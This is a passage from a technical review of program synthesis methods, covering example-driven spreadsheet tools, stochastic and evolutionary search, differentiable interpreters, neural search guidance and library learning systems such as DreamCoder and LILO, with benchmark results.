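| Over 50 table-lookup tasks from help forums and the Excel team | One for 70% of tasks, never more than three | Gulwani, Harris and Singh |
| FlashFill benchmarks, with learned ranking | One for 74% of tasks | Gulwani and colleagues |
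| 640 tasks from real customers, with learned ranking | One for 65% of tasks, two for 81% | Gulwani and Jain |

The last row is the most informative, because the researchers trained the ranking function on about 100 other tasks. On the same 640 tasks, choosing the shortest program was right 37% of the time with one example and 69% with two. The results in the first two rows are more favorable because the designers had built their languages for this kind of task. Gulwani also found several tasks that the 2011 language could not express, such as turning a date into a day of the week.

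When ranking fails, the synthesizer needs another example, and the stored programs can be used to find a useful one. Gulwani's prototype ran all of them on every row and highlighted the cells where they disagreed, so the user could correct one of these cells instead of checking the whole column. The programs only had to agree on the rows in the spreadsheet, not on every possible input. Gulwani and colleagues describe a comparison of text-extraction interfaces in which users worked faster and more accurately when the system prompted them about such disagreements.

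### Mistakes in the examples

A user can also give a wrong example. One person who tested Gulwani's prototype gave correct examples for two names but misspelled another, typing "Kimberley, J." for "Kimberly Jones". No program without conditions fitted all three examples, and the synthesizer found no condition that would separate the misspelled one from the others. It therefore set that example aside, learned a program from the other two and suggested "Kimberly, J." as a correction.

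Handa and Rinard developed a more general method in *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Data* (2020). Their synthesizer groups programs that produce the same outputs on the example inputs, then measures how far each group's outputs are from those the user gave. It can return the shortest program in the group with the smallest error, or accept a little more error for a simpler program.

Handa and Rinard tested this on 16 string tasks by deleting one character from every output, in a different place each time. "Smith, J." and "Lovelace, A.", for example, might become "mith, J." and "Lvelace, A.". When the error measure allowed for exactly one missing character, the synthesizer found a correct program for all 16 tasks, even though every output it was given was corrupted. The correct program's results were always within one character of the given outputs, and a short program is unlikely to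 reproduce deletions in such varied places. With a general measure of spelling distance, the synthesizer solved eight tasks from corrupted outputs alone and needed two or three correct outputs for the rest. The method therefore works best when the kind of mistake is known in advance.

### Why the method stays narrow

The output "Smith, J." is almost a trace of the program that produced it, because the result of each step (the surname, the comma and the initial) appears in it. The output also shows the result of each pass through a FlashFill loop, so the synthesizer finds a loop by checking whether the same rule could have produced two neighbouring stretches of text. Most programs don't show their intermediate results in their output. For example, the final balance of a loan does not show how much interest the program added each month.

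Many ordinary operators are also hard to run backwards. Polozov and Gulwani cite bitwise OR, which puts a 1 wherever at least one of its two arguments has a 1. If the output is 32 ones, each position could have come from three different pairs of bits, so there are 3³² possible pairs of arguments, or nearly two quadrillion. Multiplication and polynomials are difficult too, as they are for solvers, because a witness function would have to factor numbers or find whole-number solutions to equations.

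Designers avoid these problems by leaving such operators out, and they must choose again for every new kind of task. Gulwani, Harris and Singh used three separate languages for rearranging text, looking up words and changing the layout of tables, each with its own synthesis algorithm. To turn "6-3-2008" into "Jun 3rd, 2008", they had to supply a table of the 12 month names and another of the endings for 31 days ("st", "nd" and so on). PROSE reduces the programming work, but someone still has to decide which operators belong in the language and how to invert them.

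Gulwani and colleagues note that the more expressive a language is, the more examples it takes to single out a program. A single general-purpose language for all these tasks would therefore require more examples from the user. It would also include the operators that are hard to invert, which would slow the search.

The programs are short, too. The one that tidies phone numbers and adds missing area codes joins nine pieces across its two cases. Allowing longer programs makes the search much slower even in a small language, at least for some methods. On a task that extracts surnames, Handa and Rinard's synthesizer took 0.4 seconds with one level of joining allowed and 159 seconds with four.

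Gulwani and Jain defend this narrow scope, arguing that programming by example suits simple, well-defined tasks, for which it produces small programs that people can read and edit. They also point out that about 99% of computer users cannot program, so they may be unable to write even a short script. Programmers can benefit too. Singh once had to write a line of code for each of more than 200 countries, matching its dialling code with its name. He expected this to take an hour, but with two examples the prototype finished it in less than a minute.

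Microsoft has put the technology into several products besides Excel. A related tool, FlashExtract, extracts data from text files in PowerShell, the company's scripting system, and fields from log files in its Azure cloud service. These uses are good evidence that the method is reliable enough for commercial software, though they do not show how many people use it. More than 500 million people used spreadsheets when Gulwani published the method, so even a small share of them would be a large number of users.

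## Mutation, evolution and gradient descent

Programmers usually write something that almost works and then fix it, rather than searching through every possible program or working backwards from the output. A synthesizer can do the same by starting with a wrong program, making small changes and keeping the ones that help. There are 10²⁰ possible programs with 20 symbols and ten options for each symbol. But if every correct symbol raised the score, a synthesizer could settle the symbols one at a time, in at most 20 × 10 = 200 tries.

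### Why a small change needs a small effect

Researchers often picture the set of programs as a landscape, an idea they borrowed from evolutionary biology. Programs that differ by one small change are neighbours, and a program's height is its score. A search that moves uphill in small steps works only if neighbours have similar heights. Code often breaks this condition, as a three-line program for the average of a list shows:

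`total = 0`

`for n in numbers: total = total + n`

`return total / len(numbers)`

| Program | Output for 4, 6, 8 | Output for 10, 20, 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 6 | 20 |
| Same, but total starts at 1 | 6.33 | 20.33 |
| Same, but with × in place of + | 0 | 0 |
| "Return the first number" | 4 | 10 |

If only exact answers count, all three wrong programs score zero, even though two of them are one symbol away from being correct. If the score measures how close the answers are, the program that starts at 1 scores almost as well as a correct one, as it should. But the program with × multiplies everything by zero, so it scores worse than "return the first number", which doesn't compute an average at all. A search that compared these two would favor "return the first number" over the program that needs only one symbol changed. Parities are an extreme case, since a nearly correct parity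 program does no better than random guessing.

Working software is less fragile than this example suggests. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied and swapped pieces of code in 22 programs. On average, 36.8% of the edited versions still passed all their tests, and no program's figure was below 21.2%. Some edits are harmless because they change the order of the work but not the result, such as swapping the two recursive calls in a sorting routine. The researchers also planted bugs in 11 programs and made 5,000 variants of each that still passed its other tests, without using the test that would reveal the bug. For eight of the programs, at least one variant also passed that test.

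A search can therefore make a series of edits to a working program without breaking it, which helps with repairs, but synthesis from scratch has no working program to start from. Edits that leave the score unchanged also give the search no direction.

### Random edits to assembly code

*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) showed that random edits can produce excellent code. Its system, STOKE, takes a piece of loop-free assembly code and searches for a faster equivalent. It makes four kinds of edit: changing an instruction's operation, changing one of its arguments, swapping two instructions, and replacing a whole instruction with a random one or an empty slot.

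STOKE runs each candidate on 32 test inputs and computes a cost:

cost = number of wrong output bits + penalties for errors such as crashes + estimated running time

STOKE always accepts an edit that lowers the cost, and accepts one that raises the cost by Δ with probability e^(−0.1Δ). An edit that adds ten wrong bits therefore has a 37% chance of being accepted, and one that adds fifty has a 0.7% chance. Accepting some bad edits lets the search leave a local optimum, a program that is not the best but that no single edit improves.

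Gulwani and colleagues illustrate the rule with a solver that uses it to search for a program that returns the larger of two numbers. Suppose the current candidate is "if x ≤ 0 then y, else x", which is right on four of six examples. Changing the 0 to y makes it right on all six, so the solver would always accept that change. Changing the first x to y makes it wrong on one more example, and the solver would accept that change with 61% probability. The landscape is helpful here because a program with one wrong symbol already gets most answers right.

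Counting wrong bits gives partial credit and is fast. STOKE could run almost 500,000 tests a second but fewer than 100 proofs of equivalence, so it attempted a proof only for candidates that passed every test. A failed proof supplied a new test, as in CEGIS.

An early version of STOKE could match an optimizing compiler but rarely a human expert. Experts often use a different algorithm, which the search could not reach from the compiler's code through small improvements. It would have to build the new algorithm alongside the old one, slowing the program at every step, and then delete the old one. Schkufza and colleagues solved this by adding a first phase that starts from random instructions and ignores speed. A second phase then speeds up the correct programs that the first phase finds.

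They also changed the cost function so that a correct value in the wrong register (one of the processor's storage slots) counted as nearly right. With this change, the search found a correct program for one routine in the time the stricter version took to do slightly better than random guessing.

That routine multiplies large numbers in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. STOKE started with 116 lines of unoptimized code and found a version with 11 instructions. This version ran 1.6 times as fast as the gcc compiler's fully optimized code, and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten code. It used one multiplication where gcc's code used four. As the cost fell during the search, more of the final program's instructions were in place, so STOKE could find this program piece by piece.

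STOKE's failures support the same explanation. On the 25 *Hacker's Delight* tasks, its first phase failed on three, including rounding up to a power of two. The correct answer to that task is a binary number with a single 1, so a program that always returns zero has only one wrong bit per test. A program that returns the neighbouring power of two has two wrong bits, even though it is nearly correct. Brahma could solve this task because it uses a solver, which doesn't need a score for partly correct programs. STOKE's second phase could still speed up existing code for all three tasks.

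Schkufza and colleagues expect the same trouble with any complex computation that ends in a single yes or no. *Learning Fitness Functions for Machine Programming* (2019) reports a similar pattern for an evolutionary search, which less often found programs that return a single integer.

### Breeding programs

Genetic programming improves a population of programs at once. As Gulwani and colleagues describe it, the method starts with random programs and measures each one's fitness, such as the number of examples it gets right. It then picks parents at random, favouring the fitter ones. Crossover swaps a random part of one parent with a part of another, and mutation replaces part of a program with new random code. The method also copies some programs unchanged. The process repeats with each new generation until a program meets the specification or time runs out.

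Crossover combines code from two programs in the hope that each has solved a different part of the task. But code that is useful in one program may be useless in another. For example, swapping the bracketed parts of the parents (x + 1) × y and x − (y × y) gives (y × y) × y and x − (x + 1), and the second child returns −1 for every input.

The Santa Fe ant problem, a classic test of genetic programming, asks for a program that steers a simulated ant along a trail of food. *How Santa Fe Ants Evolve* (2013) lists reasons researchers have given for its difficulty, including a rugged fitness landscape and the failure of evolution to assemble solutions from parts of above-average fitness. PushGP, a leading system that evolves programs in a language called Push, no longer uses crossover in the setup used by Hernandez, Saini and colleagues in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025). They chose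 that setup for its strong record on standard tasks.

The choice of parents has mattered more. Selecting parents by total score can miss a program that passes only a few difficult tests but contains an idea the rest of the population lacks. Lexicase selection instead takes the tests in random order and, after each one, keeps only the remaining programs with the lowest error on that test, so specialists can also become parents. Hernandez and colleagues report that standard lexicase selection had solved 13 of 25 tasks in one benchmark, and a version that uses only a random sample of the tests in each generation had solved 17.

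Evolved programs also tend to grow without getting better, which researchers call bloat. For example, a program might multiply zero by an expression with hundreds of operations. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) explains why large program trees contain so much useless code. An operation can lose information about its inputs but never add any. Enough operations in a row can lose all of it, so that a whole subtree returns the same value whatever is in its leaves.

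Useless code can help a program's descendants survive, because a change inside it does no damage. In the same study, 90% of the parents that supplied the root of an unsuccessful child were smaller than average, which fits this explanation. Bloat also makes programs slower and harder to understand.

### Beginners' exercises and GitHub Copilot

Most of the recent evidence on genetic programming comes from two collections of exercises. PSB1, from 2015, has 29 problems at the level of an introductory course. PSB2, from 2021, has 25 problems from coding contests and courses, such as finding a greatest common divisor or working out which coins make up a sum.

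In *Choose Your Programming Copilot*, Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2021) compared the results of an early version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on a language model, with published results for genetic programming. On PSB1, Copilot solved 24 problems, and the two most successful types of genetic programming had solved 25 each. On PSB2, Copilot solved 15 and genetic programming had solved 17.

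The scoring favoured genetic programming, which was credited with solving a problem if any run in any paper had succeeded, while Copilot had ten attempts. For the six PSB2 problems that only genetic programming solved, fewer than 10% of its runs succeeded. Genetic programming could also take days, while Copilot took seconds and wrote readable code. It usually needed 100 or more examples as well, and a programmer would take longer to write those than to write a short function.

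Copilot's training data may have included solutions to such common exercises, which would have given it its own advantage. When Sobania and colleagues typed the first five words of the coin problem, Copilot completed a similar description and wrote a function for it. But it also handled a version of another problem they had altered in several places, so it was not merely recalling stored answers.

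The two methods also received different information. Copilot used a description, which often amounts to an outline of the program, while genetic programming used only inputs and outputs. Hernandez and colleagues separated these effects with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. They ran each method 100 times per PSB2 task and counted a task as solved if at least one program passed every test, including 2,000 new ones.

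| Method and specification | Solved with 200 examples | Solved with 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| PushGP, examples | 17 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, examples | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, description | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, description and examples | 18 | 18 |

Given only examples, evolution did about as well as GPT-4o. But a PushGP run could try 1,000 programs in each of 1,200 generations, while GPT-4o wrote one program per attempt, though its training had taken far more computation. GPT-4o was also much more reliable than PushGP when given a description as well as examples. It found the greatest common divisor in all 100 attempts, compared with 14 for PushGP. PushGP solved five tasks that GPT-4o did not, but none of them in more than 12 of 100 runs.

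These results are now mainly of historical interest, because language models have improved greatly since GPT-4o. The exercises also need only short functions, so the results provide little evidence about scaling.

A more recent comparison suggests that evolving programs has no inherent advantage over enumerating them. *Narcissus* (2026) tested both on 587 tasks with binary numbers, allowing five minutes per task and using a method that splits tasks into cases. Plain enumeration solved 300. With context-aware guidance from a language model, genetic search solved an average of 349 and bottom-up enumeration 350. With cruder guidance, genetic search solved 57 and bottom-up enumeration 102.

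### Making instructions continuous

In an evolutionary search, the only way to find out whether a change helps is to test it. Gradient descent calculates how to adjust every weight at once, but it needs quantities that can change gradually, and an instruction normally can't change gradually from addition to another operation. *Human-Readable Programs as Actors of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-Moderated Evolution* (2024) describes one way to make the effect of such choices gradual within an evolutionary search. Each choice of operation depends on a number plus random noise, and the system averages the results of ten runs, so a gradual change in the number gradually changes the program's average behaviour.

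A differentiable interpreter runs a weighted mixture of programs. Suppose one instruction is unknown and could be "add 1" or "double", with a weight of 0.5 each. For the input 3, the interpreter assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the results 4 and 6. If the correct output is 6, gradient descent raises the weight of "double", because that makes 6 more probable. Once every choice has one option with a weight close to 1, selecting those options gives a single program.

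*TerpreT* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016) compared gradient descent directly with three older methods: integer linear programming, an SMT solver and Sketch. TerpreT is a language for describing how programs run and which parts of a program are unknown. The researchers described 12 tasks in it, most with five examples, and automatically translated each task for all four methods. Like gradient descent, integer linear programming begins with fractional choices, but it then searches for a solution in which every choice is whole.

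Sketch solved all 12 tasks within the four-hour limit. The SMT solver and linear programming solved eight each, and gradient descent solved six. The table gives some of the results, with the success rate of the best settings for gradient descent and the solution time for the other methods.

| Task | Possible programs | Gradient descent | Linear programming | SMT solver | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
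| Invert bits (Turing machine) | 10⁴ | 100% | 0.6 s | 0.7 s | 3.1 s |
| Subtract 1 (Turing machine) | 10⁹ | 25% | 192 s | 1.6 s | 3.3 s |
| Add three bits (circuit) | 10¹³ | 0% | 38 s | 1.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Add two 2-bit numbers (circuit) | 10²² | 0% | 3.6 hours | 174 s | 355 s |
| Find the k-th item of a linked list (assembly) | 10²⁹ | 0% | none | none | 17 s |

Gaunt and colleagues used gradient descent to search for a circuit that adds three bits. They tried 120 settings with 20 random starts each, and all 2,400 runs failed. When they trained for five times as long, three runs succeeded. None of the methods, including the solvers, could find a program to merge two sorted lists, a task with about 10¹⁰³ possible programs, even in 40 hours.

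### Why gradient descent got stuck

Gaunt and colleagues studied the failures with a simple puzzle in which bits form a ring, the first bit is 0, and every bit must equal the next. The other methods easily work out that all the bits must be 0. The table shows how often gradient descent found this answer.

| Bits in the ring | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 100% | 53% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
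| Best of 100 settings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% | 0% |

Each bit starts as a random mixture of 0 and 1, and a group of neighbouring bits can settle on 1, so that each matches the next. The bit at the edge of the group is half 0 and half 1, with a 0 on one side and a 1 on the other. These two neighbours pull it equally hard in opposite directions, so the gradient is zero and learning stops. Gaunt and colleagues proved that the number of these local optima grows exponentially with the size of the ring. Adding noise to the gradient helps in small rings, but they found no setting that worked for 128 bits.

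The mixtures also lose information. To save computation, the interpreter keeps a separate probability for each variable and doesn't record how the variables are related. If a is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and b is a copy of a, the two are always equal, but the interpreter treats them as independent and calculates a 50% chance that they differ. Gradient descent can therefore settle on a blend of instructions that doesn't correspond to any working program.

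Extra parts made these problems less severe. For a small circuit that needs two gates, 36% of runs succeeded with two gates and 60% with three. The three-bit adder also became easier to find with extra gates and wires, although these slowed Sketch down. The unnecessary gates could be removed afterwards.

One response was to use gradient descent for only part of the task. Valkov, Chaudhari and colleagues (2018), in *HOUDINI*, point out that TerpreT needed a detailed handwritten template for even the simplest tasks. In their system, an enumerative or evolutionary search chooses the structure of a program, and gradient descent trains the neural networks inside it. On a grid of photographs of speed-limit signs, the system found a program for the route with the lowest total weight. The program had the same structure as a standard shortest-path algorithm, although part of each step was a trained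 network rather than readable code.

Other researchers trained neural networks to imitate programs without writing them out. Neural Turing Machines, which have an external memory, learned to imitate simple programs but made errors on inputs much longer than those they were trained on. Gaunt and colleagues suggest that networks without explicit loops and conditions tend to generalize poorly in this way.

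It is puzzling that gradient descent trains networks with billions of weights so well but did so badly on programs as small as the minimal three-bit adder, which has only five gates. This may be partly because large networks have many more parts than they need, which would fit the experiments with extra gates. Gaunt and colleagues note that an earlier system, in which a neural network chose the operations, reportedly solved tasks that their explicit programs could not. They speculate that the earlier system could develop several partial solutions side by side, and that its network was less constrained than a program with a fixed sequence of instructions.

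## Learned search guidance and reusable libraries

Most synthesizers do not improve with practice. Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) raised this objection in *DeepCoder* against differentiable interpreters, which run gradient descent afresh for every task, and it applies equally to most enumerators and solvers. Programmers improve because they learn to recognise which operations a task needs and collect routines they can reuse. A synthesizer can learn to do both. Recognising the right operations lets it try more promising programs first, and reusing routines shortens the program it has to find.

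### What a good guess is worth

Suppose that writing a program takes n choices and that a trained model gives the correct option a probability of p each time. The whole program then has probability pⁿ. If a synthesizer tries programs from the most probable to the least, it reaches the correct one after at most

1 / pⁿ = p⁻ⁿ

tries. The reason, which Nye, Hewitt and colleagues (2019) use in *Learning to Infer Program Sketches*, is that probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. If the correct program has a probability of one in a thousand, at most a thousand programs can be as probable.

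| Probability of each correct choice | 10 choices | 20 choices | 40 choices | 200 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁰⁰ |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 1 million | 10¹² | 10⁶⁰ |
| 0.8 | 9 | 87 | 7,500 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

As with pruning, the number of tries still grows exponentially, but from a smaller base. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.8 makes a program of 200 choices about as easy to find as one of 20 choices was before. A better model multiplies the length of the longest program a search can find, whereas a faster computer adds a few operations to it.

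### Predicting the ingredients

DeepCoder writes short programs that process lists of integers, using 34 functions. In one example, the input is −17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11 and the output is −12, −20, −32, −36, −68. The output numbers are all negative, divisible by 4 and in descending order. A person might correctly guess that the program keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by 4, sorts them and reverses the list. DeepCoder trains a neural network on automatically generated programs to make such guesses. Given five input-output examples, the network estimates how likely each function is to appear somewhere in the program.

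The synthesizer first searches with only the most probable functions and adds others if that search fails. Balog and colleagues assume that searching for a program of length T with C functions takes time proportional to Cᵀ. If the network's top ten functions include everything a five-step program needs, the search covers 10⁵ combinations instead of the 34⁵ possible with all 34 functions, about 450 times fewer.

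They tested this on 500 programs with three function calls. Plain enumeration needed 861 milliseconds per task to solve 60% of them, while enumeration with the network needed 27. The network made depth-first search only 2.9 times as fast. For programs with five calls, they used a network trained on programs with at most four, and it still made the search much faster. They report that the network sped up a range of search methods by a factor of 10 to 1,000 on many programs.

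Increasing the length of DeepCoder's programs from three function calls to five raised the number of possible programs from about 2 million to 10 billion, or roughly 70-fold per call. At these lengths, even a thousandfold speed-up lets the search handle fewer than two extra calls in the same time. DeepCoder could solve only the simplest problems from programming competitions, partly because its language has no explicit loops.

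### Writing a program or only its output

Balog and colleagues also trained a network to write whole programs, but it could compete with the other methods only on programs of one or two calls. A year later, Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017) made this approach work for spreadsheet tasks with *RobustFill*, a network that reads the examples and writes a program token by token in a language similar to FlashFill's. Only a few hundred real tasks were available, so they trained it on 256 million random programs, which they ran on random text.

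They then tested it on 205 real Excel tasks. The network was given four examples of each, and its program had to be right on six more. It solved 92% of the tasks when it could propose 1,000 candidate programs. Excel's FlashFill also solved 92%, but its developers had built it using these tasks.

The experiment also included a nearly identical network for neural program induction, which wrote the output for each new row directly. It solved 53% of the tasks. The matching network that wrote programs solved 81% when it could propose 100 candidates, but did only about as well as the induction network when it could propose one. Explicit programs therefore had an advantage because they could be checked. A synthesizer can run each candidate on the four examples and discard those that fail, but there is no comparable test for a predicted output for a new row.

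The induction network got some but not all of the six outputs right in 33% of the tasks, compared with fewer than 10% for the networks that wrote programs. Partly correct results could be useful in a tool that suggests one cell at a time, but not in one that fills a whole column.

Networks also handled typing errors much better than FlashFill did. Devlin and colleagues inserted random mistakes into the examples, and each wrong character lowered their networks' accuracy by about two percentage points. With noisy examples, the best network solved 80% of the tasks, while FlashFill solved 6%. However, *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) points out that purely neural synthesizers do not guarantee a correct program.

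### Tasks unlike the training tasks

RobustFill's success shows that training on random programs can prepare a network for real tasks in a small language. It is less clear what happens when a task needs a pattern that was rare in training. If a program takes 20 choices, and the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.8 in 19 of them but only 0.0001 in the other, the program is still among the 700,000 most probable. A fast enumerator can test a million short programs in a second, but a network that takes several milliseconds to write each candidate can try only hundreds in that time.

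SketchAdapt, Nye and colleagues' system, therefore lets the network leave holes in the program. For example, if the input is 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and the output is 2, 4, 6, the network may predict that the program filters the list but not which numbers it keeps. It writes `filter(input, □)`, and an enumerator fills the hole. In training, the system picks a random time budget for each program and uses the 1/probability bound to estimate which holes the enumerator could fill in that time. The network learns to produce a sketch whose holes can be filled within the budget, so it writes the familiar code and leaves holes where the enumerator can find the rest.

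The hardest test used tasks with both English descriptions and examples. In one experiment, Nye and colleagues trained the systems on 8,000 programs, none of which contained the check for odd numbers, and then gave them tasks that required it.

| System | All tasks, full training set | "Even" tasks, 8,000 programs | "Odd" tasks, 8,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SketchAdapt | 90.0% | 34.4% | 29.8% |
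| Network alone | 88.6% | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Enumeration alone | 7.3% | 23.7% | 0% |

SketchAdapt's enumerator added little when there were plenty of similar training programs. The enumerator and the neural sketch generator each solved few tasks without the other when training programs were fewer and the test was unfamiliar. SketchAdapt also relied heavily on the task descriptions, solving only 8.3% of the tasks from examples alone.

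In *Neural Guided Constraint Logic Programming for Program Synthesis*, Zhang, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2018) studied longer programs using miniKanren, a logic system that can run an interpreter backwards. Given the statement "program P turns input I into output O", miniKanren treats P as the unknown and expands it piece by piece. After each expansion, it works out what the remaining unknown parts must produce. A neural network uses these requirements, called constraints, to select which partial program to expand next.

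The researchers trained the network on 500 small programs that build lists and take them apart. On 100 new programs of the same kind, unguided search solved 27%, hand-tuned rules 82%, search guided by the network 99%, and RobustFill's network 100%. They then tried three families of tasks that become harder as N increases: repeating a symbol N times, dropping the last item of an N-item list, and moving the last item to the front. The table gives the largest N that each method solved.

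| Method | Repeat | Drop last | Move to front |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniKanren, unguided | 6 | 2 | none |
| miniKanren, hand-tuned rules | 11 | 3 | none |
| Recurrent network, without constraints | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Recurrent network, with constraints | 20+ | 6 | 5 |
| Graph network, with constraints | 20+ | 6 | 6 |
| λ² (enumeration and deduction) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Escher (bottom-up search) | 10 | 1 | none |
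| Myth (type-directed search) | 20+ | none | none |
| RobustFill, 5,000 candidates | 3 | 1 | none |

The comparison with λ², Escher and Myth is only approximate, because they were designed for somewhat different conditions. RobustFill failed to synthesize a program that repeats a symbol four times, which takes 16 construction steps, although its training programs took up to 22. Its perfect score on familiar tasks therefore said little about its performance on unfamiliar patterns, even short ones. The constraints helped because they describe only what remains to be built, and Zhang and colleagues observed that the constraints grow more slowly than the program.

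### Neural networks as stand-ins for missing code

All these guides need training tasks, but NEAR, a neurosymbolic method that Chaudhuri describes in detail, can guide the search for a single program.

NEAR starts with a partial program, puts a small neural network in each hole and trains these networks on the data. A flexible enough network can imitate any code that might go in the hole, so if the trained networks still leave a large error, no way of completing the program is likely to do much better. NEAR then turns to more promising partial programs. The error is only an approximate guide, because training can get stuck. The SQL synthesizers that try "true" in place of a missing condition are based on a similar idea.

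One of NEAR's programs recognises when a laboratory mouse is sniffing another. It classifies the behaviour as sniffing if the two mice are close together or have similar accelerations. This short rule had an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a recurrent neural network, which does not produce a readable rule.

When the finished program contains neural networks, their errors can mislead the synthesizer. SmartLabel, the system in *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, lets each network return a set of possible labels instead of one. It is guaranteed to find the intended program as long as every set contains the correct label.

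### How a routine shortens a search

In the name-formatting language introduced at the beginning, the program for "Smith, J." contains `Concat(First(Word(x, 1)), ".")`, which has six nodes and produces "J.". A synthesizer could store this piece as a reusable operation, `Initial(x, k)`, which produces the initial of the k-th word followed by a period.

The next task is to turn "Ada Mary Lovelace" into "A.M.L.". In the original language, this takes three copies of the six-node piece and two more `Concat` operations, or 20 nodes. With the new operation, it takes 11:

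`Concat(Initial(x, 1), Concat(Initial(x, 2), Initial(x, 3)))`

If each node has 10 options, the original search covers about 10²⁰ programs. The new operation adds an 11th option, so the second search covers 11¹¹ programs, or about 3 × 10¹¹. At a billion programs a second, the time falls from over 3,000 years to about five minutes.

But storing too many routines can undo this benefit. If the synthesizer had also stored 89 useless routines, there would be 100 options for each node and 100¹¹ = 10²² programs, a hundred times as many as without a library. The synthesizer therefore needs a rule for deciding what to keep, and a common one is to minimise the total size of the library and all the solutions written with it. Defining `Initial` takes six nodes and each use saves three, so it is worth storing if it is used more than twice.

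### DreamCoder's cycle

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) combined a growing library with learned guidance in *DreamCoder*. They describe search difficulty as roughly breadth to the power of depth, where depth is program size and breadth is the number of likely options at each step. The library reduces depth but adds breadth, which a neural network called the recognition model then reduces.

DreamCoder cycles through three phases. In the wake phase, it tries to solve a set of tasks by enumerating programs in the order the recognition model ranks them, and keeps up to five solutions for each task.

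In its "abstraction" phase, DreamCoder looks for routines that would make the solutions shorter. Solutions may share a routine that isn't visible at first. For example, a program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number may each write the recursion differently. DreamCoder rewrites both programs in many equivalent forms until the common part appears, which is the function `map`, which applies an operation to every item in a list. It stores the roughly 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite these two programs in a graph with a million nodes, using the same kind of sharing as FlashFill.

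DreamCoder trains its recognition model in the "dreaming" phase. A typical domain has only 100 to 200 tasks, too few to train a neural network well, so DreamCoder writes random programs with the current library, runs them to create new tasks and solves those tasks. Half of the training data comes from these "dreams" and half from real tasks. As the library improves, the random programs more closely resemble useful ones.

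Sorting a list shows how the cycles build on each other. DreamCoder first learned a routine for filtering a list, used it to build one that finds the largest number, and used that to build one that finds the n-th largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. This program has five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. Written with only the starting operations, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

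They tested DreamCoder in eight domains, including these:

| Domain | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 108 from the 2017 SyGuS competition | 3.7% solved before learning, 79.6% after |
| Line drawings | 160 images, half kept for testing | nearly 100% of test tasks |
| Towers of toy blocks | 107 towers, half kept for testing | nearly 100% of test tasks |
| Physics equations | 60 laws and identities | 93% after eight cycles |
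| Basic list programming | 20 beginners' exercises | all 20 |

The last two results are for tasks that DreamCoder had practised on, so they show that it could build a useful library but not how well the library would work on new tasks. The text-editing result is stronger evidence of performance on new tasks, because DreamCoder trained on 128 other tasks. With an hour and eight processors per task, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the competition's best solver, CVC4. The competition supplied a hand-picked set of operations for each task, while DreamCoder used one library for all of them.

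Ellis and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. In every domain, the full version solved more test tasks than versions without the library or without the recognition model. It also did better than versions that stored whole solutions instead of looking for shared parts. On drawings and towers, no alternative solved more than 60% of the test tasks. Across domains, solve rates tended to be higher when the library's routines built on one another in more layers (a correlation of 0.79).

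### Faster compression and readable names

DreamCoder's abstraction phase does not scale well because the number of ways to rewrite a program grows exponentially with the program's size. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stitch, a tool that avoids most of this rewriting. Stitch builds a routine from the top down and checks it against the existing programs at each step.

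In the name language, Stitch might evaluate the unfinished routine `Concat(□, ".")`, which matches every place where a program adds a full stop. Filling the hole (□) makes the routine more specific, so it cannot match any new places. The total size of the code at the existing matches is therefore an upper limit on how much any finished version could save. If Stitch has already found a routine that saves more than this limit, it can discard the unfinished routine and all its completions.

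Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as DreamCoder's method, used about a hundredth of the memory and found libraries of similar quality. It compressed collections of several hundred programs, which averaged 76 to 189 symbols in length, in a few seconds to a few minutes. DreamCoder's method could not handle even the simplest of these collections. *AbstractBeam* (2024) used Stitch's approach to add library learning to bottom-up search.

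But a synthesizer still has to find programs before it can compress them. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) note in *LILO* that DreamCoder needed more than two months of processor time to learn a single domain, much of it spent discovering basic routines that programmers already know. Their system searches for programs both by enumeration and by having a language model propose solutions from task descriptions, and it uses Stitch to build the library. Compression usually takes seconds, so LILO can rebuild the whole library in every cycle and drop routines that proved to be poor choices.

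The language model initially did worse with the library than without it. Stitch gives its routines names like `fn_42`, which made the example programs hard for the model to interpret. LILO asks a language model to name and describe each routine after seeing how the solutions use it. For example, the model changed the name of `fn_42`, which matches a, e, i, o or u, to `vowel_regex`. A later routine could then define a consonant as anything that is not a vowel. An enumerator would have to find the vowels among about 12 million (26⁵) combinations of letters. LILO solved more tasks than a version of DreamCoder that also used descriptions in all three domains tested: text editing, questions about simple scenes, and drawing.

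More recent systems also use language models to build libraries. One example Chaudhuri cites, LaSR, searches for equations that fit data and uses a language model to extract general concepts from the best ones to guide later search. It found a new scaling law for language models. In 2025, Chaudhuri still listed scalability as one of the field's two main challenges. Models trained on large amounts of code could guide the search well when a program followed familiar patterns, but generating programs with an entirely new structure remained difficult.

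### What the learner starts with

Library learning reduces the need for a hand-designed language but does not remove it. In most domains, DreamCoder started with well-chosen functions such as `map` and `fold`, which combines the items of a list into one result.

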